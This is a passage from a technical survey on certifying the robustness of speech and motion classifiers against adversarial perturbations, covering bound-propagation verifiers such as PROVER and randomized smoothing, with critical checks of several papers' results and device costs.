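Defences against faults often depend on features that an attack lacks. MCSTN would treat an attacker's altered readings as valid because the mask would mark them as present. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation would usually have little effect on the averages and covariances that REFIT compares, so REFIT would probably leave it in place. Defences against small perturbations are just as narrow, since a reversed axis or a 300-millisecond offset far exceeds the perturbations they are designed to handle.

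The Alexa music tests described earlier measured robustness to both ordinary and adversarial sound on the same detector. Ordinary guitar music hardly affected the Echo, while adversarial music at the same volume made it miss most wake words. White noise also affected the speech recognizer DeepSpeech much less than adversarial sound of the same amplitude did.

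## Verifying recurrent networks for speech and motion by bounding every step

Tests with noise, faults or attacks can try only some of the perturbations within a given size limit. Half a second of speech at 8 kHz contains 4,000 samples. Even if each sample could only move up or down by a fixed amount, there would be 2^4,000 combinations, and a robustness certificate has to cover all of them and everything in between. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that produces such certificates. The 2021 revision calls the program PROVER and applies it to spoken words and physical activities.

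Recurrent networks process a recording one short slice at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each slice to the next.

### Bounding a whole region of signals

If each audio sample can change by up to ε, the allowed recordings fill a box around the clean one. PROVER computes a region that contains every output the network could produce for a recording in that box. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the region, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

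The computed region is usually larger than the true set of outputs because finding the exact set would take too long. The extra space can't produce a false certificate, but it can prevent PROVER from certifying a recording that is robust.

The simplest way to compute such a region is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the smallest and largest possible values of each number and ignores how the numbers depend on one another. If x is between 2 and 4 and y is a copy of x, then x − y is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2.

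PROVER also keeps two linear functions for each number, a lower bound and an upper bound, written in terms of numbers computed earlier. To compare two scores, it replaces each number with the appropriate bound and repeats this until only the audio samples remain. The result has the form c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and its smallest value over the box is

c + Σ wᵢxᵢ − ε · Σ |wᵢ|

where the xᵢ are now the clean samples. In the example with x and its copy, the two cancel and the bound is exactly zero. PROVER needs a bound above zero for the correct label's score minus each wrong label's score.

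### Squares and logarithms in the audio front end

An attacker changes the waveform, so the proof has to start there and not at the log-mel features. Cutting the sound into frames, taking the Fourier transform and adding up the energies within each band are linear operations, so PROVER's bounds pass through them without loss. Only the logarithm and the squaring that turns the Fourier transform's output into energy need approximation.

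For a number x between l and u, the bounds on the square are

(l + u)x − ((l + u)/2)² ≤ x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line touches it in the middle. The logarithm bends the other way, so its lower line joins the ends and its upper line touches the middle.

If x is between 2 and 4, these formulas give 6x − 9 ≤ x² ≤ 6x − 8. The energy e = x² must therefore lie between 3 and 16 (the true range is 4 to 16). Over that range, 0.129e + 0.712 ≤ log e ≤ 0.105e + 1.251. Putting the two steps together gives

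0.773x − 0.447 ≤ log x² ≤ 0.632x + 0.409

For this one feature, the lines allow values from 1.10 to 2.94, a wider range than interval arithmetic's 1.39 to 2.77. The lines become useful when the network combines features. Neighbouring frames and bands overlap, so many features depend on the same samples. Suppose two features both equal log x² and the network subtracts one from the other, so the true difference is zero. Interval arithmetic allows a difference of up to 1.39 in either direction, while the lines allow at most 0.57.

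The lower line for the square can fall below zero when the range is wide, where the logarithm is undefined. In that case, PROVER uses a flatter line that stays at or above zero.

When Ryou and colleagues used linear bounds on the square and logarithm, PROVER certified 86 percent of correctly classified spoken-digit recordings at a budget of −90 dB, compared with 61 percent when they used intervals for those two operations. At −80 dB, the figures were 70 and 20 percent.

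### The product inside an LSTM cell

PROVER handles a common kind of recurrent network called long short-term memory (LSTM). For each slice, an LSTM cell computes

c = σ(f) · c′ + σ(i) · tanh(g)

h = σ(o) · tanh(c)

Here c is the cell's memory, c′ is its memory from the previous slice, and h is its output. The numbers f, i, g and o are weighted sums of the new slice's features and the previous output. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it sets how much of the other factor is kept. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

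The products are hard to bound because both factors can vary. Over a rectangle of possible values for x and y, σ(x) · tanh(y) forms a curved surface, and PROVER needs one flat plane below it and another above it. It finds the lower plane, Ax + By + C, in three steps:

1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle and computes the height of the surface at each.
2. It solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, to find the plane that stays below the surface at all 100 points with the smallest total gap.
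3. It computes how far the plane rises above the surface anywhere else in the rectangle, and lowers the plane by that amount.

The third step makes the bound sound, meaning valid at every point. A simpler case is a line that must stay below the curve tanh(y) for y between −1 and 1, fitted using only two sampled points, at −0.5 and 0.5. The best line for those points is 0.924y, which touches the curve at both. But at y = 1 the line is at 0.924, above the curve at 0.762, so PROVER has to lower the line by about 0.16.

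Sampling more points reduces the necessary shift. PROVER can compute this shift exactly because the largest overshoot must occur at a corner of the rectangle or at one of a few points found by solving polynomial equations.

An earlier verifier, POPQORN, found each plane by gradient descent, which was slower. In a test on images cut into seven strips, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image and PROVER's method took 65. PROVER also certified larger perturbations.

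### Choosing among several planes

A plane that fits one product less closely overall can still be better for the whole proof, because the proof may depend mainly on one corner of the rectangle, where that plane is tighter.

PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound. One uses points from the whole rectangle, and the others use points from the four triangles formed by cutting it along either diagonal. All five must be valid over the whole rectangle. Any weighted average of valid lower planes, with positive weights that add up to 1, is also valid, so PROVER can adjust the weights without risking a false proof.

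It adjusts them for all the products in the network at once, using gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score. If the bound is still not above zero after 100 rounds, the recording remains uncertified.

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the gain with a single cell that has two labels and one input between −1.2 and 1.2. The second label's score is always higher than the first's, by at least about 0.10. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.30 on this difference, single planes give −0.03, and weighted planes give +0.02. A certificate requires a positive bound, so only the weighted planes provide one. In an image test with three LSTM layers, weighted planes certified 95 percent of images and single planes 65 percent.

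In this search, PROVER adjusts the proof to rule out failures, whereas PGD adjusts the input to find one. Stopping the search too early can leave a robust input uncertified, but it can't produce a false certificate.

### How many words PROVER certified

Ryou and colleagues tested the first 100 correctly classified recordings from each dataset. Their networks were 83.6 percent accurate on the Free Spoken Digit Dataset and 80 percent accurate on the 35 words of Speech Commands. Judging by its layer sizes, the Speech Commands network has about 43,000 weights, which is small enough for a microcontroller. However, a version compressed for the device would be a different network and would need its own proofs.

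They state budgets as peak-relative levels, so −100 dB lets each sample change by 10^(−100/20), or one part in 100,000, of the recording's peak.

| Recordings | Planes | Budget | Largest change, in steps of 16-bit audio | Certified (percent of correctly classified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Single | −80 dB | 3.3 | 70 |
| Digits | Single | −90 dB | 1.0 | 86 |
| Speech Commands | Weighted | −100 dB | 0.33 | 46 |
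| Speech Commands | Weighted | −110 dB | 0.10 | 75 |

Ryou and colleagues don't give the sizes in 16-bit steps. The conversion uses a step of 1/32,768 of full scale and assumes that the recording peaks at full scale. If it peaks at half of full scale, the allowed changes are half as large.

At −100 dB, the certified change is about a third of the smallest difference that 16-bit audio can store. An attacker who edits the stored samples must change at least one of them by a full step, which exceeds the certified limit. Rounding a sound to 16 bits can also exceed it, since the rounding error can be half a step. The Speech Commands certificates are therefore important as a demonstration of the method but offer almost no practical protection.

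Attacks use far larger changes than these certificates cover. The tests of VIC-KD, the distillation method for small keyword spotters, let each sample change by 0.0015, which is 150 times the −100 dB budget for a full-scale recording. The digit certificates at −80 dB cover changes large enough to alter a 16-bit file, but that budget is still one-fifteenth of the VIC-KD budget. At −70 dB, or about ten 16-bit quantization steps, weighted planes certified twice as many digits as single planes.

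Certified accuracy on Speech Commands was about 60 percent at −110 dB and 37 percent at −100 dB, measured over all clips, including those the network got wrong without any perturbation. This dataset is harder than the digits partly because PROVER has to rule out 34 wrong labels instead of nine.

### Finer divisions and longer computation

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, present DeepPrism, a verifier built on the same approach. PROVER fits the lower and upper planes separately, whereas DeepPrism fits them together to make the space between them small and compact. With a single pair of planes, this helped greatly on images of handwritten digits, where DeepPrism certified 83 percent in one test and PROVER 45 percent. It helped only slightly on speech, where DeepPrism certified 46 percent of Speech Commands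 recordings at −100 dB and PROVER 44 percent.

Dividing the rectangle more finely made a bigger difference on speech. The table shows DeepPrism's results on Speech Commands. The times appear to be in seconds per recording.

| Division of the rectangle | Certified at −100 dB (percent) | At −90 dB | At −80 dB | Time at −100 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single pair of planes) | 46 | 14 | 3 | 15 |
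| 2 triangles | 31 | 14 | 0 | 214 |
| 4 triangles | 52 | 27 | 4 | 201 |
| 16 rectangles | 67 | 30 | 6 | 458 |

The result for two triangles is odd, because the search could have given all the weight to the single plane and done at least as well as the first row. The gradient descent must have stopped too early, so the method may be able to certify some of the recordings it left uncertified.

Even with 16 rectangles, the method certified hardly any recordings at −80 dB. The computation also has to be done in advance on a powerful machine. At 458 seconds per window, certifying an hour of audio with a new window every half second would take 38 days.

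PROVER's planes also work outside speech. *STR-Cert* (2024) uses them to certify models that read text in images.

### A larger network for motion data

For activity recognition, Ryou and colleagues trained a network with four LSTM layers of 256 units each on the six basic activities in HAPT, and it reached 88 percent accuracy. The network receives up to six seconds of acceleration and rotation readings in half-second slices, without the squaring and logarithms used in an audio front end.

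Weighted planes certified more inputs than single planes at every budget. Verification was faster than for the speech networks, even though this network is far larger, because PROVER had only five wrong labels to rule out. The network has around two million weights, which is far too many for the microcontrollers that run many activity recognizers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a large network, but not how robust a typical small one is.

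### Why the bounds loosen over time

Each product leaves a gap between its lower and upper planes, so the next slice starts from a region that is too large. The recurrent weights can enlarge it further. Wider ranges also make new bounds looser. For the square, the gap between the two lines is ((u − l)/2)², so doubling the range quadruples the gap.

A simple model shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose each slice multiplies the existing error by a and adds 0.01:

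new error = a · old error + 0.01

If a is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. If a is 1.1, the error is 0.11 after eight slices but more than 1,000 after 98, the number of slices in a typical second of audio. The factor a describes the bounds, not the network, so the error can grow even when the network's real response to an old sound fades.

When Ryou and colleagues fed images to a network in strips, PROVER certified 91 percent of the images with four strips but 63 percent with seven. PROVER could also certify larger perturbations of the last strip than of the first, because errors from the first strip pass through every later step.

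Refining the bounds also helps less on long sequences. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split the range of an important value in two and verify each part separately, which allows tighter bounding lines. In one set of tests on simple recurrent networks, this let 30 of 50 previously failed proofs on images succeed with eight-step sequences, but only 4 of 50 with 32-step sequences. They leave streaming classifiers for future work.

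PROVER's speech tests used short sequences. The digit recordings averaged about 15 slices, and a one-second Speech Commands clip would have about eight if the slices didn't overlap. Certifying a network that receives the usual 98 frames would probably be much harder.

A spotter that resets its state for every window of a stream keeps each sequence short, and its certificates are easy to combine. If no sample in the stream changes by more than ε, then no sample in any window does either, so certifying each window separately at ε protects all the predictions together. But every window needs its own certificate, and with 7,200 windows in an hour, even a 99.9 percent success rate would leave about seven uncertified.

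A network that never resets its state is harder to verify because, at 100 frames a second, a proof covering one minute would have to follow 6,000 steps. Certificates that rely on random noise avoid this problem because they don't follow the calculations inside the network.

### Star sets and the product problem

Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, use a different kind of region called a star set. A star has a centre c, a list of directions v₁, …, vₘ, and linear limits on how far one can move along them:

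x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with the limits applying to α₁, …, αₘ

For example, the centre (2, 2), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and limits of −1 to 1 on both α₁ and α₂ describe a square. Adding the limit α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 cuts off one corner. Linear operations turn one star exactly into another, so they add no approximation error.

The products in an LSTM cell are again the difficulty. Pal and Johnson define the product of two stars as a new star whose centre is the product of the two centres and whose directions are those of both stars, unchanged. This can't be right in general. For example, two numbers that each range from 1 to 3 can be written as 2 + α and 2 + β. Their product is 4 + 2α + 2β + αβ, which ranges from 1 to 9. The definition keeps the centre, 4, and the original directions. If these are added together, the result is 4 + α + β, which ranges only from 2 to 6.

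A region that leaves out possible outputs can lead to a false proof, so the published percentages are valid certificates only if the software computes the product in a different, sound way.

One of the results also looks inconsistent. Pal and Johnson tested recordings of nine men pronouncing Japanese vowels, with 12 features at each time step. At a budget of 50 percent of the mean value, their method certified 68 percent of recordings when only the first feature could change throughout the recording, but 75 percent when all 12 could. Changing only the first feature is a special case of changing all 12, so an exact method should not certify more recordings when all 12 can change, unless the two budgets were calculated differently.

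Even if results of this kind were sound, they would be hard to compare with PROVER's, because Pal and Johnson perturbed the extracted features rather than the waveform. Neither of their datasets tests keyword spotting, and one consists of computer-generated white, pink and brown noise. They also leave real-time streams for later work.

### A guarantee for every pair of similar inputs

Each PROVER certificate applies to one known recording. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader property of an activity recognizer. Its verifier, TwoSafe, covers every pair of inputs that differ by at most ε in each feature, including inputs no one has recorded.

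No useful classifier can give both inputs in every such pair the same label, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The guarantee therefore applies only when the network's confidence in both predictions is above a threshold. TwoSafe follows the two inputs through the network together and bounds their difference directly, which gives a tighter bound than bounding each output separately and subtracting.

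The network is non-recurrent, with 500 units, and takes 561 summary features from UCI HAR as input, each scaled to between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee held at every confidence threshold tested, from 0.6 upward, and each proof took less than 13 seconds. With ε = 0.01, it held at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.6, TwoSafe found a pair of inputs with different labels, and at 0.7 and 0.8 it reached no answer within two hours.

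This version of the guarantee still allows an attacker to turn a confident correct prediction into an unconfident wrong one. A stricter version rules that out by requiring high confidence in only one of the two predictions. For ε = 0.01, Athavale and colleagues could prove the stricter version only at a confidence threshold of 0.99.

The larger budget is a tenth of the smallest Sah and Ghasemzadeh used in their transfer attacks on motion data. It also limits changes to the summary features, and a change to one sensor reading can alter many of those features by different amounts. To guarantee robustness to changes in sensor readings, a verifier would also have to bound the feature calculations, as PROVER does for the audio front end.

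## Randomized smoothing for one spoken command or one motion window

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label. Researchers call this whole procedure a smoothed classifier. The certificate that randomized smoothing produces applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network on its own.

### From a vote to a guarantee

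Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem that most later work uses. Take any classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input x. Suppose f gives the noisy input the label c with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the label c to x + δ for every perturbation with

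‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the recording, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most copies must keep their label. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. If 99 percent of the cloud is on the correct side, that boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, so the cloud has to move that far before the correct label loses its majority.

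For example, a one-second clip of "yes" at 16 kHz might have an RMS level of 0.1 and be smoothed with noise of σ = 0.01. If the network classifies 99 percent of the noisy copies as "yes", the certified radius is 0.0233. A perturbation of size 0.02 could lower that share to 63 percent at worst, so "yes" would still be the most common prediction. A perturbation at the full radius gives an SNR of about 55 dB.

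The added noise gives an SNR of 20 dB and has an l2 norm 54 times the certified radius, but random noise does much less harm than a designed perturbation of the same size.

The network must usually be trained with similar noise to classify such noisy copies correctly. More noise permits larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 percent.

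No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it. It first runs the network on about 100 noisy copies to pick the most likely label. It then runs the network on thousands more, counts how many receive that label, and calculates a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is above one half, the program uses it in the formula; otherwise it abstains. At the usual failure level of 0.001, a certificate is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1 percent.

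### Three certificates for one clip

In a keyword spotter, the meaning of the certificate depends on where the noise enters. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, compared three versions on the 12-class Speech Commands task:

- **Noise on the waveform:** the certificate covers changes to the audio samples.
- **Noise on the log-mel features:** the certificate covers changes to the features.
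- **Noise on the waveform, followed by clipping:** the certificate again covers changes to the audio samples, but for a classifier that clips every sample to between −1 and 1 before the network receives it.

The table gives their results for noise added to the waveform. A clip counts as certified if the label is correct and the radius is above zero.

| σ | Certified (percent) | Median radius | SNR at the median radius |
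|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25 | 0.008 | 84.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55 | 0.016 | 78.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.65 | 0.032 | 71.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10 | 0.064 | 65.9 dB |

With σ = 0.02, log-mel smoothing certified 91.59 percent of the clips, compared with 92.10 percent for waveform smoothing. On recordings of environmental sounds, log-mel smoothing certified 68.42 percent and waveform smoothing 65.53 percent. Park and colleagues warn against reading the higher percentage as greater robustness, because a distance between features can't be converted into a distance between waveforms.

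The logarithm is one reason. With a natural logarithm, doubling the energy in one band of one frame changes that feature by 0.69, more than ten times the largest radius the log-mel test could certify at this noise level. Doubling the energy in a quiet band takes only a faint sound, so an attacker with a loudspeaker could exceed that radius with a tiny change to the waveform.

Clipping lowered the certified share from 92.25 to 80.05 percent at σ = 0.0025. Park and colleagues present this as evidence that processing after the noise is added changes the perturbation. They report that clipping made the total change to the signal about 270 times as large as the noise. However, their SNR figures imply that they scaled the recordings to an RMS level of 1. Ordinary speech at that level often exceeds ±1, so clipping would also cut off much of the clean speech. At that level, a change 270 times as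 large as the noise has about two-thirds of the l2 norm of the recording itself.

The lost accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from distorted speech. On a device that stores samples between −1 and 1 and records speech at an RMS level near 0.1, clipping after such faint noise would alter only the loudest peaks. If the device clips, it is right to include that step in the certified classifier, because the certificate then applies to what the device runs.

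Their result for peak normalization has a similar problem. Their formula restores the clean clip's peak after adding noise, so the signal should hardly change. But they report a change 351 times as large as the noise, which would fit a program that scaled every peak to 1 instead.

### The number of runs limits the radius

Every median radius in the table is 3.2 times σ. Park and colleagues do not comment on this, but it follows from their settings. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower confidence bound on p at a failure level of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n), and no result can be better. The limits for different numbers of runs are:

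| Runs, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Park and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each clip. For the median clip, the network must have given all 10,000 copies the same label, so the radius reflects the number of runs rather than how much the clip could withstand. Ten times as many runs could raise the maximum radius by only 19 percent.

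Louder noise would probably have raised the certified radius much more. The certified share stayed near 92 percent as σ increased eightfold, and even the loudest noise had an SNR of 34 dB. The tests did not use enough noise to show the trade-off between noise and accuracy.

The same limit explains a difference that Park and colleagues attribute to waveform energy. At every noise level, the median SNR was 7 dB higher for environmental sounds than for Speech Commands, so the certified perturbation was smaller relative to the signal. The median radii were identical because both had reached the limit. The environmental clips last five seconds instead of one, so at the same RMS level their l2 norm is √5 times as large, which raises the SNR by 20 · log₁₀(√5) = 7.0 dB. The difference is therefore not evidence that either classifier is more robust.

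An SNR of 65.9 dB allows a perturbation about 1/2,000 the amplitude of the speech. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, every sample could change by 0.00005. The attacks on VIC-KD's small keyword spotters allowed changes 30 times as large. PROVER's budget of −100 dB allows only 0.000005 per sample if the clip peaks at 0.5. Smoothing thus covered changes ten times as large as PROVER's for a similar share of clips, though on an easier task with 12 classes instead of 35. PROVER's certificates apply to the unmodified network and have no failure probability.

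### Certifying the statistics of a motion window

Activity recognizers can use the same theorem, but Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) argue in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* that the usual norms suit such data poorly. In the HAPT dataset, they found many pairs of windows from different activities in which no reading differed by more than 1.5. The Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes changed a reading by more than that. A perturbation of this size could turn a window of one activity into a real example of another, so the new label would be correct. This is a good reason to avoid large perturbation budgets, but it doesn't rule out small ones.

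Belkhouja and Doppa's method, TSA-STAT, limits how much an attack can change summary statistics of each channel, such as the average, standard deviation and skewness. The attacker searches for a polynomial that transforms the readings so that their statistics stay nearly the same but the classifier gives the window a wrong label chosen by the attacker. They tested the method on nine datasets, including two for activity recognition, HAPT and WISDM.

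Their certificate concerns the average of each channel. The program picks a test offset for each channel and repeats the following steps 5,000 times:

1. It adds random noise centred on the offsets to the window and classifies the result.
2. It adds random noise centred on zero to the original window and classifies that too.

If the most common labels from the two steps differ, the program does not certify the window. Otherwise, it computes a bound d from the probabilities of the top two labels. Belkhouja and Doppa say the recognizer will give the same label to any altered window whose channel averages are all within d of the original window's.

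The proof doesn't establish this claim, because it compares noise centred on zero with noise centred on a fixed offset. It can therefore cover only perturbations that add the same amount to every reading in a channel. Many other perturbations leave a channel's average unchanged, such as changing the readings (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, −1, 3, −1). On a phone at the waist, standing and walking have similar average accelerations because gravity dominates both. If the claim were true, a recognizer with a certificate for a standing window could not correctly label a walking window with the same averages.

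A certificate for constant offsets could still be useful, since a sensor whose zero point has drifted adds nearly the same error to every reading. It would not cover an attacker who changes the signal's shape, or any change in standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, because a constant offset leaves all of these the same.

The formula for the bound appears to contain an error as well. For one channel with noise variance v, it has the form

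d² = max over a of 2K(a) / (a · v)

where K depends on the probabilities of the top two labels and a is a parameter that the program adjusts to get the largest bound. In the smoothing theorem on which the proof builds, v multiplies K instead of dividing it. That makes sense, because an offset is harder to distinguish from louder noise. With v = 0.1, one of the settings in the tests, the published formula gives a bound ten times as large as the theorem allows.

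The program also treats the label frequencies from 5,000 runs as exact probabilities, without allowing for sampling error. Belkhouja and Doppa report that about 28 percent of WISDM windows had a bound of at least 1. Unless their software uses a different formula, that figure is not a valid guarantee even for constant offsets.

A certificate can also use a distance that allows for shifts in timing. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses dynamic time warping, which aligns two signals by stretching and compressing them before comparing them, but it certifies anomaly detectors, not activity recognizers.

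### One recognizer with five masks

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, return to ordinary l2 smoothing and try to enlarge its certified radii. Averaging the scores of several networks for each noisy copy is a known way to do this, but training five networks takes five times as long as training one. Dong and colleagues instead train a single network to behave like an ensemble of five.

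During training, they add noise and set a random 10 percent of the time steps in each window to zero. For certification, they use five fixed masks of this kind. The network classifies each noisy copy once under each mask, and the averaged scores determine that copy's vote, so 1,000 noisy copies require 5,000 runs of the network.

Averaging helps because noise affects the masked versions somewhat differently. Suppose the correct label leads by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across noisy copies. The lead is then positive 84 percent of the time, which gives a radius of σ. If the leads under different masks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them lowers the variance to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 0.77. The lead is now positive 90 percent of the time, and the radius grows to 1.29σ. This calculation assumes the scores are normally distributed, but the certificate doesn't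 depend on that, because the smoothing theorem applies to any classifier, including one that averages over masks.

The closest data to activity recognition that Dong and colleagues used were CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ, none of which is a standard dataset for the task. They contain accelerometer readings of cricket umpires' arm signals, with 12 classes and 300 readings per window. With σ = 0.4 and a convolutional network, the masks raised the average certified radius by 1 to 7 percent and changed accuracy by between −3 and +1 percentage points.

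On CricketX, the larger of these gains gave an average radius of 0.87. If the readings are in standard deviations, as is usual for these datasets, every reading in the window could change by 0.05 within that radius. That is an SNR of about 26 dB, so the certified perturbation is far larger relative to the signal than in the Speech Commands tests. The added noise was 20 times as loud relative to the signal as in those tests, and the window had 300 numbers instead of 16,000.

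Dong and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with PGD under an l2 budget. The table shows the attack's success rate on CricketX, in percent.

| Recognizer | Budget 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 22 | 43 | 67 |
| Smoothing, one network | 12 | 18 | 32 |
| Smoothing, five separately trained networks | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| Smoothing, masks on scattered time steps | 10 | 18 | 33 |
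| Smoothing, masks on continuous stretches | 9 | 20 | 39 |

Ordinary smoothing provided most of the protection. The masks helped slightly at the smallest budget, but at the largest they had no effect or reduced the protection. They worked much better on ChlorineConcentration, a chemical sensor dataset whose classifiers were easier to attack. At a budget of 0.25, smoothing alone lowered the attack success rate on this dataset from 98 to 55 percent, and adding scattered masks lowered it to 24 percent.

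Masks also work better with some networks than others. On CricketX, at the same noise level, masks reduced the accuracy of a network with recurrent layers from 73 percent to between 67 and 69 percent. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to recurrent networks' sensitivity to missing values.

### Ten thousand runs on a small device

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on a desktop graphics processor to certify one small photograph with 100,000 runs of the network, and 110 seconds for a larger one. Keyword spotters are much smaller networks, but they also run on much less powerful processors.

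The wake-word detector on an 80 MHz microcontroller described earlier takes 361 milliseconds to compute the features of a one-second window and 9 to run the network. Noise on the waveform requires new features for every copy. Noise on the features requires them only once. For a faster chip, *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) gives times for a small bird-sound detector at 480 MHz, which needs 21 milliseconds for the network and 53 for the network and features together. The totals per window would be approximately:

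| Chip and location of the noise | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MHz, waveform | 37 seconds | 62 minutes |
| 80 MHz, features | 1.3 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 480 MHz, waveform | 5.3 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 480 MHz, features | 2.1 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

After computing the features, the wake-word detector has time for about 15 runs of the network before the next window is due. Even if all 15 agreed, it could certify a radius of at most 0.33σ, and only for changes to the features.

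Battery life is a further obstacle. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) found that microcontrollers draw nearly constant power while running a model, so their energy use is proportional to running time. Ten thousand runs would use roughly 10,000 times the energy of one.

A developer could certify test recordings on a powerful computer in advance and have the device take only the vote, which needs fewer runs. Cohen and colleagues got 65 percent accuracy on ImageNet with 100 runs per image, although the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images. But 100 runs still take too long on either microcontroller, and the certificates would not cover sounds the device records later.

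Voting with few runs also lets an attacker make the classifier abstain. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can leave the correct label with barely more than half the votes, and 100 runs are too few to detect such a small lead reliably. When a wake-word detector abstains, it ignores the user, which may be all the attacker wants.

Several methods reduce the number of runs. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer runs commonly shortened the radius by only about 20 percent. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) presents a procedure that fixes the radius in advance and stops as soon as there are enough votes to decide whether the classifier meets it. On small photographs, this took an average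 of about 530 to 2,200 runs, depending on the radius, instead of the usual 100,000. On the 80 MHz chip, 530 runs on noisy features would still take about five seconds.

Other methods replace most of the runs with an estimate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once and approximates how noise would spread its scores. In tests on images, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4. The calculation treats the network as nearly linear around the input. Its confidence bound allows for error in sampling from the approximate distribution, but the certificate also depends on how closely that distribution matches the network's real behaviour under noise. *RRISE* (2026) trains a separate model to predict the radius, then calibrates the predictions to make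 them conservative.

*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) avoids repeated runs on a stream by using one noise sample per prediction and guaranteeing average performance rather than individual labels.

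## A guarantee for average performance over a whole stream

*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, by Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, gives a guarantee for a model's average performance over a stream, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the stream gets longer. The model runs only once per prediction, so it needs little more computation than an ordinary model.

### An attacker who saves up

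Certificates for separate windows are enough if the attacker faces the same limit at every moment. But an attacker may be able to attack harder at one moment by holding back at others. For example, a loudspeaker can stay silent for an hour and then play a loud sound over the wake word.

Suppose a stream has 100 items, each a short piece of signal, and each window contains two items. A certificate protects every window against perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 0.5. An attacker who may change the items by 0.1 on average can't change any prediction by spreading the perturbation evenly. With the same total, however, the attacker could change ten items by 1 each, which exceeds the certified radius in every window that contains one of them.

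Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi therefore limit the average. The stream is x₁, …, xₜ, and at each step the model makes a prediction from the latest w items. Its performance at step i is fᵢ, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attacker replaces each xᵢ with x′ᵢ to lower the average of the fᵢ, subject to

(‖x₁ − x′₁‖₂ + … + ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖₂) / t ≤ ε

This budget also covers an attacker who can change only a few items. For example, changing 10 items in 1,000 by 2 each uses an average budget of 0.02. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) considers an attacker who may attack k of n items and must make a final decision about each item as it arrives.

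The guarantee covers two kinds of attacker. The first changes each item once, before the model receives it, and the same altered item appears in every window that includes the item. Attacks using sound or vibration that reaches the sensor work this way. The second can change an item differently each time it appears in a window, as malicious software between a device's memory and its network could. For this attacker, ε limits the average change over all w copies of every item. Both may know the model's weights and the entire clean stream in advance, so the guarantee also holds against attackers of live speech, who know much less.

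### Total variation distance

The proof needs a measure of how much a perturbation can change the distribution of noisy inputs. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If one coin lands heads 50 percent of the time and another 70 percent, the distance is 0.2. For distributions with densities p and q,

TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

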